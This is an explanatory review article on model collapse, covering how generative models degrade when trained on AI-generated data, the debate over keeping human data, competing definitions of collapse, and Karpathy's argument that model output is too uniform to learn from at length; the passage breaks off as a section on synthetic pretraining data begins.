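# Model collapse: training AI on AI-generated data, and whether running out of human text limits progress

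## The original finding: models trained on their own output lose the rare cases

Model collapse is the degradation that can occur when successive generative models train on the output of earlier ones. It became a research topic in 2023, soon after ChatGPT brought machine-written text to a mass public, because developers collect much of their training data from the web, where that text appears. It also matters for forecasts of AI progress, because developers who run short of human writing may turn to synthetic data, which comes from models rather than from people or measurement of the world. Researchers use "collapse" for rising error, the loss of rare cases and low diversity, which are different problems. The original finding is mainly about the loss of rare cases, although its best-known experiment measured error.

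A language model is a probability distribution over text. Given the tokens so far (units of about 0.8 of an English word), it assigns a probability to every possible next token. The probability of a passage is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each given the tokens before it, p(x₁)·p(x₂|x₁)·p(x₃|x₁,x₂) and so on (Xie and Hu, 2026, *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures*). Training adjusts the model until it assigns high probability to the passages in the training set. To write new text, a program draws a token from the distribution, appends it, and repeats. If someone posts the result online, a crawler may collect it for the next training set. Each round of fitting a model to data and sampling new data from it is called a generation. The tail of the distribution consists of rare cases, such as uncommon words or facts that only a handful of pages mention.

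Test error is how badly a model predicts real data it did not train on. For language models, researchers report it either as cross-entropy loss, the average of −log p per token, where p is the probability the model gave to the actual token, or as perplexity, the exponential of that average. A perplexity of 34 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 34 equally likely tokens at each step, so lower is better. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think* that both measures are based on averages, which can hide poor predictions of rare cases.

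### Early collapse, late collapse and their causes

The term "model collapse" comes from *The Curse of Recursion*, a May 2023 preprint by Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2023). They first called the effect "model dementia", then renamed it after mode collapse, a fault in which some image generators end up producing only a limited set of pictures. A revised version by Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, appeared in Nature in July 2024. Both versions distinguish two stages. In early collapse, a model begins to lose information about the tail of the distribution, where the rare cases lie. In late collapse, it converges to a distribution that bears little resemblance to the original, often with much less variance. One reason for separating the stages is that a model in early collapse can still seem to perform well on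 ordinary text.

The Nature article traces the process to three kinds of error that build up over generations:

- Statistical approximation error comes from finite samples. Each time a model's output becomes the next training set, some information may fail to make it into the sample. Shumailov and colleagues treat this as the primary cause. It vanishes as the sample grows to infinity.
- Functional expressivity error comes from a model too limited to represent the data. A single bell curve fitted to data with two humps is wrong however much data there is. On its own this error does its damage once, at the first generation, because afterwards the data have a shape that the model can reproduce.
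- Functional approximation error comes from the learning procedure, for instance from biases in the training algorithm or from the choice of objective. It would remain even with infinite data and a perfectly expressive model.

These errors can add up or offset each other. A more expressive model may fit either the data or the noise better.

In their 2023 preprint, Shumailov and colleagues listed only two categories of error and held that without sampling error the process would not continue past the first generation. But the supplement to the later paper, *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, describes a density-estimation model with a built-in preference for smooth solutions, whose estimates become sparser at each generation even in the limit of infinite data. Larger samples slow the loss that comes from sampling, but they can't correct a bias that the learning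 procedure repeats in every generation.

### How a rare outcome disappears

Sampling error is easiest to see in a model that only copies the observed frequencies of separate outcomes, such as words. Suppose one word has a true probability of 1/1000 and the training set holds 1,000 draws. The word should appear once on average, but the chance that it doesn't appear at all is (1 − 1/1000)^1000, or about 37%. In that case the model gives it a probability of zero, so the word can never appear in the model's output and no later generation can recover it. If the word instead appears two or three times by luck, the model will overestimate its probability, but chance can lower the frequency again in later generations.

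Shumailov and colleagues also give the probability that an outcome with original probability q eventually disappears, which is 1 − q. Resampling keeps the outcome's expected frequency at q, since each new sample is right on average. But the data stops changing only when one outcome fills the whole dataset, and with probability 1 this eventually happens. The outcome's final frequency is therefore either 1 or 0, and for its expected value to be q, the outcome must fill the dataset with probability q and disappear with probability 1 − q. The word above thus has a 99.9% chance of eventually disappearing, compared with a 37% chance of being missing from a single sample. Even a word that makes up half of all the text has a 50% chance of eventually disappearing.

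An outcome can take a very long time to disappear. *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally, 2024) shows that if an outcome occurs λ times in the original dataset, the chance that it is still present after k generations is at least 1 − exp(−λgₖ), where g₁ = 1 and each later value is 1 − exp(−gₖ₋₁). The bound is close to exact for rare outcomes in large datasets, and for those it gives the following figures.

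| Occurrences in the original data | Still present after 1 generation | After 10 generations | After 100 generations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63% | 16% | 2% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 82% | 18% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 86% |

A word's chance of being lost depends on how many times it occurs in the training data, and a larger corpus helps only if it raises that count. A word that occurs once in a corpus of a trillion words is about as likely to be lost as one that occurs once in a corpus of a thousand. Unlike frequency tables, real language models generalise and can assign some probability to a phrase that never occurred in training, so this arithmetic is more a guide to the mechanism than a forecast.

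All of this assumes the replace setting, in which each generation trains only on data from the model before it and discards everything older. Shumailov and colleagues give a more general rule for building the new dataset, which mixes output of the newest model (with weight α), data from the previous generation (β) and original data (γ), but their proofs set the last two weights to zero. The Nature article originally misprinted this condition, and *Author Correction* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2025) fixed it. But the caption to the article's own diagram of the process describes new data being added to the old at each step, and presents this as a picture of what happens on the internet. The difference matters because other work, including *Collapse or Thrive*, suggests that how training uses the available data can contain the problem.

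### The Gaussian theorem

For continuous data the main result is a theorem about the Gaussian, or normal, distribution. Take M numbers, compute their mean and variance, draw M fresh numbers from the bell curve with that mean and variance, throw the old numbers away, and repeat. The theorem in the Nature article covers any number of dimensions and starting data of any shape, but one dimension is enough to see the mechanism. Start from mean μ and variance σ². One generation then does this:

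μₙ₊₁ = μₙ + (σₙ/√M) · Z

σ²ₙ₊₁ = σ²ₙ · χ²/(M − 1)

Here Z is a random draw from a standard bell curve, and χ² is a chi-squared random number whose average is M − 1. Shumailov and colleagues prove that as the loop repeats, the fitted variance shrinks to zero with probability 1, and the expected distance between the fitted distribution and the true one grows without limit. These two results have separate causes.

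The shrinking variance is the continuous version of the vanishing word. It happens even though the estimator is unbiased: dividing by M − 1 makes the multiplying factor χ²/(M − 1) average exactly 1, so the expected variance stays at σ². The variance in individual runs still shrinks because the changes compound. A quantity that rises by 50% and then falls by 50% ends at 75% of where it began, even though the two changes average zero. Over many generations, the variance falls towards zero in nearly every run, while a very few runs with huge variance keep the average at σ².

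The distance grows because the mean drifts. Shumailov and colleagues use the Wasserstein-2 distance, which measures roughly how far one would have to shift probability to turn one distribution into the other. For two bell curves in one dimension, its square is (μₙ − μ)² + (σₙ − σ)². At each generation the mean takes a random step with variance σ²ₙ/M. Since the expected value of σ²ₙ is always σ², the expected squared drift of the mean is nσ²/M after n generations. With a sample size of M = 100, it reaches σ² after 100 generations and keeps growing without limit. The expected value of the spread term, (σₙ − σ)², is 2σ² − 2σ·E[σₙ], which can never exceed 2σ². In a single run, this term approaches σ² as the fitted spread goes to zero.

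Schaeffer and colleagues use this split to argue, correctly, that the loss of the tails does not cause the error to diverge. But their formula wrongly shows the spread term tending to zero, which would require the fitted spread to return to the true one. The supplement to *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* gives the early growth of the expected squared distance as (3/2)σ²/M per generation. Two thirds of that growth comes from the drift of the mean, and the rest from the spread term before it levels off.

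In a typical run, the distribution becomes very narrow and ends up centered in somewhat the wrong place. The mean moves in steps proportional to σₙ, which shrink away as the variance does, and Suresh and colleagues show that it settles at a constant. The theorem's unlimited growth appears in the average over all possible runs because the rare runs whose variance exploded dominate that average.

Suresh and colleagues find that the number of generations before the spread becomes negligible grows roughly in proportion to the sample size M. They conclude that forgetting takes a long time when samples are large and the fitting is close to optimal. But the expected distance stays finite forever only if the sum 1/M₀ + 1/M₁ + 1/M₂ + … converges, which requires the sample size to grow faster than linearly from generation to generation. Shumailov and colleagues suggest that quadratic growth may be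 needed.

They also tested small generative models, training each generation from scratch on the previous one's output. A mixture model fitted to two clusters of points, with a thousand samples per generation, fit the clusters poorly by generation 50 and had shrunk nearly to a point by generation 2,000. After only 20 generations, an image model trained on handwritten digits produced pictures that looked like a blend of all the digits.

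### The language-model experiment

The experiment that drew most attention used OPT-125M, Meta's language model with 125 million parameters. Shumailov and colleagues fine-tuned it, which means they continued training the finished model on a smaller dataset. They used wikitext2, a collection of Wikipedia articles. Fine-tuning reduced the model's perplexity on the wikitext2 test set from 115 to 34.

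To make the next training set, they cut the original one into blocks of 64 tokens and had the model continue each block for another 64. This gave an artificial dataset of the same size as the real one, and a model with no error at all would have reproduced wikitext2 exactly. They then fine-tuned a model on the artificial text, generated again, and went on to generation 9. They repeated each experiment five times with different random seeds, in two versions:

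- With no real data kept, and five passes over the data in training, perplexity on real text worsened by 20 to 28 points. From a start of 34, that means somewhere between 54 and 62.
- With a random 10% of the original data mixed in at every generation, and ten passes over the data, Shumailov and colleagues report only minor degradation.

The second version changed both the real data and the number of passes, so it does not cleanly measure the effect of the 10%. The direction of the result is still striking, given how little real text that version used.

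Average perplexity is a poor measure of how models handle rare cases, so Shumailov and colleagues also used the first model, which was fine-tuned on real text, to score its successors' output. A growing share of that output was text to which the first model assigned high probability, as the theory predicts when the tail is thinning. But the output also developed a long tail of sequences so improbable that the first model would never have produced them. These were new errors, unrelated to the rare cases in human writing. Schaeffer and colleagues count the experiment as evidence that the models made up material, not that they lost the original tail. That seems a little too strict, since the output did drift towards probable text, but the experiment never directly tested whether rare words or facts had disappeared.

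The theory assumes random sampling, but the experiment generated text with a five-way beam search, which keeps the five most probable partial continuations at each step and discards the others. This search favours likely text, so it would reduce rare cases even with unlimited samples. Xie and Hu list this kind of narrow decoding among the things that remove rare events from a generated corpus. The published results cannot separate the degradation caused by the search from the degradation caused by finite samples. The experiment was also biased in the other direction, towards less degradation, because the prompts came from the original training set. Human text therefore kept influencing what the models generated even when none of it remained as training material.

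Much of the generated text was repetitive, a common fault of language models that might have explained the result by itself. Shumailov and colleagues therefore ran the loop again with a repetition penalty of 2.0. The penalty pushed the models towards less likely continuations, the next models were trained on those, and perplexity was double the original. So repetition was not the whole cause, although a penalty that strong also distorts the text.

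The standard illustration is a prompt about who designed the towers of English parish churches before 1360. The generation 0 model continues with revival architecture and is fluent but already muddled, describing an 18th-century church that dates from the late 19th century. Generation 1 moves to St Peter's Basilica, which it places in Rome or Buenos Aires. By generation 5 the continuation is a list of languages, and by generation 9 it is a list of jackrabbits with black, white, blue, red and yellow tails. The decline is less steady than usually described. The preprint shows generation 7 in place of the Nature article's generation 5, and that continuation is a fairly fluent passage from an imaginary newspaper interview. The example is a single prompt, and the supplement shows six of its continuations.

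The preprint and the Nature article quote the same perplexity figures and plot the curves on the same axes. Schaeffer and colleagues describe the preprint's curves as climbing at first and then falling back to a plateau 12.5% to 50% above the first model. From a starting perplexity of 34, that is about 38 to 51, and the lower end presumably belongs to the runs that kept some real data. The loss of 20 to 28 points would then fit the worst generations better than the last ones. Either way, the error levels off within nine generations, whereas in the Gaussian theorem it grows without limit. In the preprint's introduction, Shumailov and colleagues wrote that fine-tuned language models showed only early signs of collapse. The Nature article omits that sentence, though it states that complete collapse may or may not occur.

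The evidence on language is thin given how much people have relied on it. OPT-125M was a very small model even in 2023. Fine-tuning keeps every generation close to the same pre-trained starting point, which probably reduces the damage, and nine generations are few when the theorems describe what happens as the number goes to infinity. Shumailov and colleagues wrote that they could easily repeat the work with larger models and without fine-tuning, but chose not to because of the carbon emissions from training. That leaves a solid mathematical mechanism for the loss of rare cases and a small demonstration that a language model gets worse when trained on its own most likely output.

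The researchers' advice was more moderate than either paper's title. They argued that models can keep learning over the long run if developers preserve access to the original data and keep finding new data that no language model wrote. They thought that anyone who had crawled the web before machine-generated text spread would have an advantage. Because nobody had a reliable way to track model output at scale, they suggested that companies share information about the origin of what they publish. They also thought rare cases mattered because improbable events often concern marginalised groups, and a model that drops those events treats the groups less fairly.

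## The reply: keeping the human data stops error from growing without limit

The replace setting doesn't match the web well, because old pages stay online when a new model comes out. In the accumulate setting, each generation trains on the original real data plus all the synthetic data made so far. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) compared the two settings in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* and found that keeping the old data stops the error from growing without limit. They use "collapse" to mean rising test error or, in their theorems, error that grows without limit. This definition doesn't cover the loss of rare cases, and in one of their own experiments rare cases disappeared while the error rose only slowly.

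### Language models trained from scratch

The OPT-125M experiment fine-tuned a model that had already been pretrained. Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained language models from scratch, with 9 million to about 125 million parameters, on TinyStories, a 470-million-token collection of simple children's stories. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote those stories, so even the "real" data are synthetic, and the experiment tests the value of keeping the original dataset rather than human text specifically. In each generation, a new model made one pass over its training set and then wrote a dataset as large as TinyStories.

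They generated text at two temperatures. Temperature is a setting that adjusts the model's probabilities before the program draws a token. At 1.0 the draw follows the model's own probabilities, while a lower value favours likely tokens. These are the test losses (cross-entropy, so lower is better) for the smallest model:

| Training data | Generation 1 | Generation 4 | Generation 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
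| Replace, temperature 1.0 | 1.82 | 2.39 | 2.91 |
| Replace, with a growing synthetic dataset | 1.82 | 2.18 | not run |
| Accumulate, temperature 1.0 | 1.82 | 1.74 | not run |
| Replace, temperature 0.3 | 1.82 | 5.82 | 9.85 |
| Accumulate, temperature 0.3 | 1.82 | 1.75 | not run |

A loss of 1.82 corresponds to a perplexity of about 6, and a loss of 9.85 to about 19,000. The larger models followed the same pattern. The largest model's loss rose from 1.71 to 2.23 by generation 4 when data were replaced, and fell to 1.59 when data accumulated.

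By generation 4 the accumulated training set is four times as large as the original, and its size alone might explain the result. The second row of the table controls for size with a training set that grows just as fast but consists entirely of the latest model's output. This closes only about a third of the gap between replacing and accumulating data.

The loss in the accumulate setting may have fallen because one pass over a larger dataset takes more training steps, rather than because the models learned from the synthetic stories. Gerstgrasser and colleagues repeated the experiment with a fifth of TinyStories, where the first model reached a loss of 2.56. Adding three synthetic datasets reduced the loss to 2.28, but three passes over the real stories alone reduced it to 1.99 with fewer training steps. The accumulate runs also cover only about five generations, too few to show by experiment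 that error has a limit.

### Molecules and faces

The molecule experiment first trained GeoDiff, which generates the three-dimensional shapes of drug-like molecules, on 40,000 real shapes. Over eight generations, the test loss stayed roughly constant when new synthetic data was added to the earlier data. When the new data replaced the earlier data, the loss jumped in the first generation trained on synthetic data and then changed little.

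The results for images are less reassuring. Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained variational autoencoders, which compress images into a short code and learn to rebuild them, on 200,000 photographs of celebrities' faces. When generated images replaced the earlier data, the models ended up producing essentially one face. When generated images were added to the earlier data, the error still rose from generation to generation, though much more slowly. The generated faces still varied in major features such as gender, but glasses and accessories seemed to disappear.

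The model trained on accumulated data could still accurately reconstruct glasses when given a test photograph of someone wearing them. But it had stopped generating them unprompted, which is enough to remove them from the next synthetic dataset. Keeping the original photographs therefore preserved the model's abilities better than it preserved the variety of its output.

### Why the error stays bounded in regression

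Linear regression shows why accumulation works. Each example has d input numbers, drawn independently from a standard bell curve, and a label equal to a weighted sum of those numbers plus noise of variance σ². The first model estimates the weights by least squares from T examples. Its predictions plus fresh noise become new labels for the same inputs, and the next model trains on them. Test error is the expected squared distance between the estimated weights and the true ones. Fitting one batch of T examples adds an error e whose expected squared size is σ²d/(T − d − 1).

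When data are replaced, generation n inherits the previous weights and adds a new error, so ŵₙ = ŵₙ₋₁ + eₙ. The errors are independent, so their expected squares add up:

test error (replace) = n · σ²d/(T − d − 1)

When data accumulate, generation n fits n batches at once. Because the batches share the same inputs, the fitted weights are the average of the weights that each batch would give by itself. The first n − 1 batches average to ŵₙ₋₁, since that is how the previous model got its weights. The newest batch alone would give ŵₙ₋₁ + eₙ. Averaging all n therefore gives ŵₙ = ŵₙ₋₁ + eₙ/n. The new batch supplies only a share 1/n of the data, and squaring turns this into 1/n²:

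test error (accumulate) = (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²) · σ²d/(T − d − 1)

The sum in brackets never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. A growing but fully synthetic dataset falls between the two cases. Its larger samples cut the squared error added in generation n to 1/n of the original amount, but no older data hold the weights in place. The sum is then 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n, which grows like log n and has no limit. With σ² = 1, d = 32 and T = 100, the formulas give these errors:

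| Setting | n = 1 | n = 10 | n = 100 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replace | 0.48 | 4.8 | 48 | none |
| Growing, fully synthetic | 0.48 | 1.4 | 2.5 | none |
| Accumulate | 0.48 | 0.74 | 0.78 | 0.79 |

Accumulating data limits the error, but the synthetic data never help in this model. After ten generations the training set holds 1,000 examples and the error is 0.74, which is worse than the 0.48 from the original 100. A thousand real examples would have given 0.033. The comparison with 1,000 real examples matters more to a developer who hopes to substitute synthetic data for scarce human text.

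### When the training budget is fixed

Training on everything ever produced also takes more computing power with each generation. *Collapse or Thrive*, by Joshua Kazdan and colleagues, therefore adds a third setting, in which all data stay in the pool but each generation trains on a random sample of constant size. The original data's expected share of that sample shrinks as the pool grows, falling to 1% when the pool holds a hundred equal batches.

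Kazdan and colleagues tried this in five settings: fitting bell curves, kernel density estimation (which builds a distribution by placing a small bump on every data point), linear regression, fine-tuning language models, and training them from scratch on TinyStories. The error was higher than with full accumulation and lower than with replacement. It usually levelled off, while with replacement it typically kept growing. This is probably the most useful comparison for forecasting, although a real developer would not have to sample the pool blindly.

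They also revisited the bell-curve experiment behind the Gaussian theorem. If data accumulate in batches of 100, the expected variance settles at 98.4% of the true variance, σ², and the mean's expected squared error levels off at 1.6% of σ² instead of growing without limit. Kernel density estimation was a partial exception. With the simplest choice of bump width, its error can still grow, though very slowly, as data accumulate, but a more careful choice prevents this.

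Another experiment in *Collapse or Thrive* tested whether the number of real examples matters more than their share. The researchers fine-tuned Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, on many mixtures of real and synthetic answers to users' requests. Both mattered, but the number explained more of the variation in test loss (59%, against 34% for the share). With 1,024 real examples or fewer, adding a modest amount of synthetic data improved the model. With more than 1,024, adding synthetic data almost always made it worse. In some cases, training on real data alone worked better than training on a mixture with ten times as many real examples.

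### The rejoinder: a floor under the error

That last finding is close to what critics of the optimistic view predict. Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*, ask whether larger datasets still help when a fixed share of them is synthetic. In their regression model, a share p of the N training examples has labels from a slightly wrong set of weights. For large N and inputs of the simplest kind, the test error is approximately

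σ²d/N + p²c²

where c² is the average squared gap between the synthetic and the real labels, leaving noise aside. More data shrink the first term but not the second, so the error stops falling at p²c². Giving the synthetic examples less weight doesn't remove the floor unless the weight goes to zero, which amounts to throwing them away.

Dohmatob and colleagues state in their abstract that as little as 1% synthetic data can have this effect. *Context Collapse* (2026) puts the figure at 0.1%, but the formula has no threshold. Any fixed synthetic share produces some floor, though it can be very low. If c² and σ² are both 1, a 1% share gives a floor of 0.0001, and the ordinary error falls to that level only at 10,000 examples per input dimension. A 10% share gives a floor of 0.01, which the ordinary error reaches at 100 examples per dimension.

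The result depends on c² staying constant as the dataset grows. A developer who used the extra data to build a better generator would lower the floor too. The theorem also treats any data whose distribution differs from the test distribution as synthetic, so badly labelled human data would produce the same floor. The theorem is therefore about persistent bias in training data, and how far it applies to a given language model depends on how biased that model's synthetic text is.

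The experiments support a slowdown more clearly than a halt. In small networks that classify handwritten digits, progress slowed and eventually stopped as the synthetic share rose. Dohmatob and colleagues trained a GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters on mixtures of original and synthetic children's stories. Moderate amounts of synthetic text slowed the improvement from extra tokens, but the researchers did not observe the plateau they expected. Their theory also predicts that poor synthetic data can hurt larger models more, but that this trend reverses once a model has more parameters than training examples. Among models trained only on synthetic stories, deeper ones did better below 10 billion tokens and worse above 30 billion.

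### Eight definitions of collapse

Much of the disagreement comes from the word itself. Schaeffer and colleagues went through 28 papers and found eight definitions of model collapse:

- Three concern test error: a catastrophic rise, any rise compared with training on real data alone, and growth without limit over the generations.
- Four concern the shape of the distribution: variance shrinking towards zero, separate clusters vanishing or blurring together, the tail disappearing, and the appearance of invented data that the real distribution would not produce.
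- One concerns scaling, meaning a change in how quickly extra data reduce the error.

Gerstgrasser and colleagues' clearest example is an experiment by Alemohammad and colleagues, who trained the image generator StyleGAN2 on photographs of faces and kept the real photographs as synthetic ones accumulated. The error doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off. Alemohammad and colleagues counted any rise in error as collapse and concluded that keeping real data only delays inevitable degradation. Gerstgrasser and colleagues counted only growth without limit, so they cited the same result as evidence that accumulating data avoids collapse. Each conclusion follows from its definition, but the first doesn't reflect that the error stopped rising, and the second doesn't reflect that it doubled.

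Whether the regression results show collapse also depends on the definition. With accumulation, the error is at most 64% above that of the first model, which is collapse if any rise counts but not if only unlimited growth does. The extra data also fail to reduce the error, which is the problem described in *Strong Model Collapse*. The two theorems can both be true because they apply to different settings. The accumulation theorem applies to a fixed amount of real data followed through many generations, and the one in *Strong Model Collapse* applies to a growing dataset whose synthetic share stays constant.

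Schaeffer and colleagues also argue that the catastrophic predictions rest on unrealistic conditions. Nobody deletes all other data and trains a frontier model only on its predecessor's output. Leading developers use more computing power and more and better data with each model. Meta, for example, trained the first Llama on 1.4 trillion tokens and the third on 15 trillion. Schaeffer and colleagues still regard the loss of the tail as a real threat that deserves more attention.

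The criticism of deletion is convincing. The growth of training sets is weaker evidence, because their size does not show how much of the text people wrote. Rylan Schaeffer and Sanmi Koyejo co-wrote all three papers that make the case for accumulation (*Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, *Collapse or Thrive* and the survey of definitions), so the papers are not independent of one another.

### How long collapse takes

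Even in the replace setting, sampling error alone reduces diversity slowly. *Lost in Retraining* (Jangjoo, Marsili and Roudi, 2025; published in Physical Review Letters in 2026) derives the speed for several simple models. If diversity is measured as the chance that two random draws differ, then for a model that only copies observed frequencies, each generation of M samples multiplies the expected diversity by 1 − 1/M. After t generations, about e^(−t/M) of it remains. It halves in about 693 generations with samples of 1,000, and in about 693,000 with samples of a million.

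The result is similar for continuous data. A bound from Suresh and colleagues implies that with 1,000 samples per generation, a bell curve has a 95% chance of losing nine tenths of its spread within about 21,000 generations. This is an upper bound, so the actual time may be considerably shorter.

After ten generations with samples of 1,000 words, expected diversity has fallen by only 1%, but most words that occurred once in the original sample are gone. Diversity here is the chance that two randomly drawn words differ, which depends almost entirely on common words, so it can stay high while a large part of the vocabulary disappears.

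Real models can also degrade far faster than these figures suggest. In the TinyStories experiment, the loss rose from 1.82 to 2.39 within four generations, although each dataset held hundreds of millions of tokens. With that much data, sampling noise in a simple frequency table would hardly be noticeable after four generations. Fitting error is the more likely cause. A small model that makes one pass over its data reproduces it imperfectly, and its successor learns the imperfections. The model's flexibility also matters. Jangjoo and colleagues find that expected entropy, a measure of how varied a source's outputs are, falls faster in models with more parameters.

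### How much real data is enough

Whether keeping human data stops error from growing depends on the kind of model and the kind of error. Jangjoo and colleagues study exponential families, a class of distributions that includes the bell curve and the Poisson distribution, which describes counts. They show that adding a single outside data point in each generation can prevent collapse, even if the number of synthetic points grows without limit. More synthetic points dilute the influence of the real one, but they also reduce the random drift it has to counteract, and the two effects balance.

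Preventing collapse in this sense does not make a model accurate. For a Poisson distribution with a true mean of 10, the theory implies that with one real point per generation, the fitted mean varies around 10 with a standard deviation of about 2.2. Two real observations and no synthetic data would give the same precision. *Scientists come up with way to overcome AI 'Data Cannibalism'* (2026), King's College London's announcement of the journal paper, describes one point as enough "in all cases", but in the preprint, the result depends on the model and on the source of the outside data. The announcement also mentions similar evidence for restricted Boltzmann machines, a simple type of neural network, and leaves larger networks for future work.

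In *When Models Don't Collapse*, Barzilai and Shamir (2025) study the broader class of models fitted by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the parameters that make the training data most probable. In their setting, synthetic data accumulate alongside the original data. Under standard statistical assumptions, the model can avoid collapse even as the real share of the data goes to zero. They prove that without some such assumptions, collapse can happen arbitrarily quickly even though the original data remain in the training set.

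The available theorem for transformers, the architecture behind current language models, relies on a stronger condition than keeping the human data. *A Theoretical Perspective* (Fu et al., 2025) shows that a constant share of real data ensures convergence. The result concerns in-context learning, where a model picks up a task from examples in its prompt, so it does not directly cover training on web text.

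A small supply of real data can fail to prevent collapse when a model generates text at low temperature, which favours outputs that are already likely. *Heat Death of Generative Models in Closed-Loop Learning* (2024) proves that a single output then eventually takes over the dataset, even if the initial real data remain and a limited amount of outside data is added in each generation. The TinyStories run at temperature 0.3 showed no such damage after four generations of accumulation, but it measured test loss rather than the variety of the output, and four generations may be too few to show the long-term outcome the theorem describes.

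A single real data point can offset random drift because the drift shrinks as the synthetic sample grows. Low-temperature sampling shifts the data in the same direction every time, and a larger sample does not reduce that shift. Offsetting it requires either a substantial share of real data or an outside check on the model's output. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* finds that an external verifier, either a person or a better model, can prevent collapse.

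## Karpathy's objection: model output is too uniform to learn from at length

Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, has an objection to synthetic data that applies even without successive generations of models training on each other's output. In October 2025 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, that samples from language models are "silently collapsed", meaning that a single model gives a narrow range of answers to the same prompt.

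His example was a book. In his view, people learn from a book by thinking about it and discussing it with friends, so the text prompts them to produce their own synthetic data. Models have no such stage in pretraining, the long first phase in which they learn to predict the next token of a huge body of text. Karpathy said that if a model wrote reflections on each chapter to fill this gap, any one would look reasonable but ten would all be the same, and a model would get much worse if it kept training on them.

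Karpathy was making two claims. The first is that extra reflections soon stop adding anything, which follows if they really are as alike as he says. The second is that training on them does harm, presumably because it pushes the model further towards the answers it already favours, but this needs to be tested by experiment.

In the original finding, rare cases are lost by chance from one generation to the next. The narrowness Karpathy describes exists in a single model before any retraining, and drawing more samples doesn't remove it. Checking samples one at a time won't reveal it, because it is visible only across many answers to the same prompt.

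### Three jokes or a thousand

Entropy puts a number on this. If a source produces outcome i with probability pᵢ, its entropy in bits is

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

For equally likely outcomes, entropy is the base-2 logarithm of the number of outcomes. Karpathy said that ChatGPT, when asked for a joke, has only about three. Three equally likely jokes have an entropy of about 1.6 bits, and a thousand have about 10. The number of jokes a model can produce matters less than how often it tells each one. A model that can produce a thousand jokes but tells three of them 99% of the time has an entropy of about 1.75 bits, hardly more than if it had only those three.

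Low entropy limits how many different outputs repeated sampling can produce. Ten requests to the three-joke model produce nearly three different jokes on average, and a thousand requests still produce three. A model with a thousand equally likely jokes would produce almost ten different ones in ten requests and about 632 in a thousand. Reflections on a chapter would differ in wording even when the ideas are the same, so counting distinct texts would overstate their variety.

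### How firmly he holds the view

Karpathy first said there was possibly no fundamental solution, but a few minutes later he told Patel that he didn't know whether the problem was "super fundamental", and he hadn't done the experiments. He thought developers could probably train a model to keep its entropy higher, but the result would be tricky to control because the model might start using extremely rare words or drift into a language of its own. He also thought that most tasks people want from models don't require diversity, which would explain why the leading labs hadn't put more effort into preserving it.

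Karpathy said that distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model, works extremely well and that almost every small model is a product of it. Those outputs are synthetic data too, so his objection is better read as being about a model learning at length from its own outputs.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz doubted that the problem is hard. In *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*, he wrote that it had "skill issue" written all over it and that there were many things he would want to try. He didn't list them, so his reply is a different guess about how hard the problem is.

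Karpathy has changed his mind about coding agents. Simon Willison (2026) quotes him as saying in February 2026 that they basically didn't work before December and basically have since. In March he told the hosts of No Priors, in *Andrej Karpathy on code agents, autoresearch and the loopy era of AI*, that he had hardly typed a line of code since December. In May he joined Anthropic's pretraining team to help launch a group that uses the company's model Claude to speed up pretraining research, according to Axios' *OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy joins Anthropic* (2026). It is unclear whether he has also revised his view of synthetic data. Better coding agents don't settle that question, because writing a program usually takes one good answer, and he had already said that most such tasks don't need variety.

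### What narrows a model's output

Part of the narrowing probably comes from the training that follows pretraining. Preference tuning pushes a model towards answers that human raters like, and reinforcement learning pushes it towards answers that earn a high score. In a common version of both, the ideal result multiplies each answer's original probability by e^(r/β) and rescales, where r is the answer's score and β sets how strongly training penalises departures from the original model. This can turn a mild preference into a near-certain choice. If two answers start out equally likely, one scores 0.3 higher, and β is 0.1, the better answer gets 95% of the probability, and the entropy of the choice falls from 1 bit to about 0.27. Karpathy made the general point that this training narrows output in an earlier talk, according to vmisra's notes, *Two quick takeaways from Karpathy's talk*, which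 add that image generators narrow in the same way as preference tuning increases.

Measuring this effect directly would require many answers to the same prompt, from the same model before and after tuning. The closest evidence here comes from Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and datasets. It ran 90 experiments on synthetic pretraining data and described them in *The Synthetic Data Playbook* (2026). *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the same project, compares the output of several small models that rewrote web pages as maths problems.

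Qwen 3, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, began 7,619 of 10,000 such rewrites with the same heading. The rewrites by Hugging Face's own SmolLM2 had 1,897 different openings. In a smaller sample, Qwen 3 followed the instructions every time, while only 68% of SmolLM2's outputs contained a complete solution. Yet models trained on SmolLM2's text scored higher on benchmarks, averaging 16.55 against 14.49 across four formats. Niklaus and colleagues call the uniformity "template collapse" and report a modest negative correlation (−0.29) between rigid formatting in the training text and the trained models' scores.

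This is weak evidence that uniform text makes poor training data. The shared heading was "Problem:", and we can infer little from it about how varied the problems were. SmolLM2 had also been trained on rewriting tasks, which could explain its advantage even if diversity played no part. And every rewrite started from a different web page, whereas Karpathy was talking about repeated answers to the same chapter.

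### Rephrased pages and invented textbooks

*Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (Kang, Ardalani and colleagues, 2025), the largest controlled study of synthetic pretraining data, compares two ways of making that data. The researchers trained more than 1,000 language models with up to 3 billion parameters on up to 200 billion tokens. A 7-billion-parameter Mistral model wrote the synthetic text. In the first method, it rephrased pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, either in clear encyclopedic English or as questions and answers. In the second, it wrote textbook chapters using only keywords from the archive. The researchers then measured test loss on 15 collections of English text.

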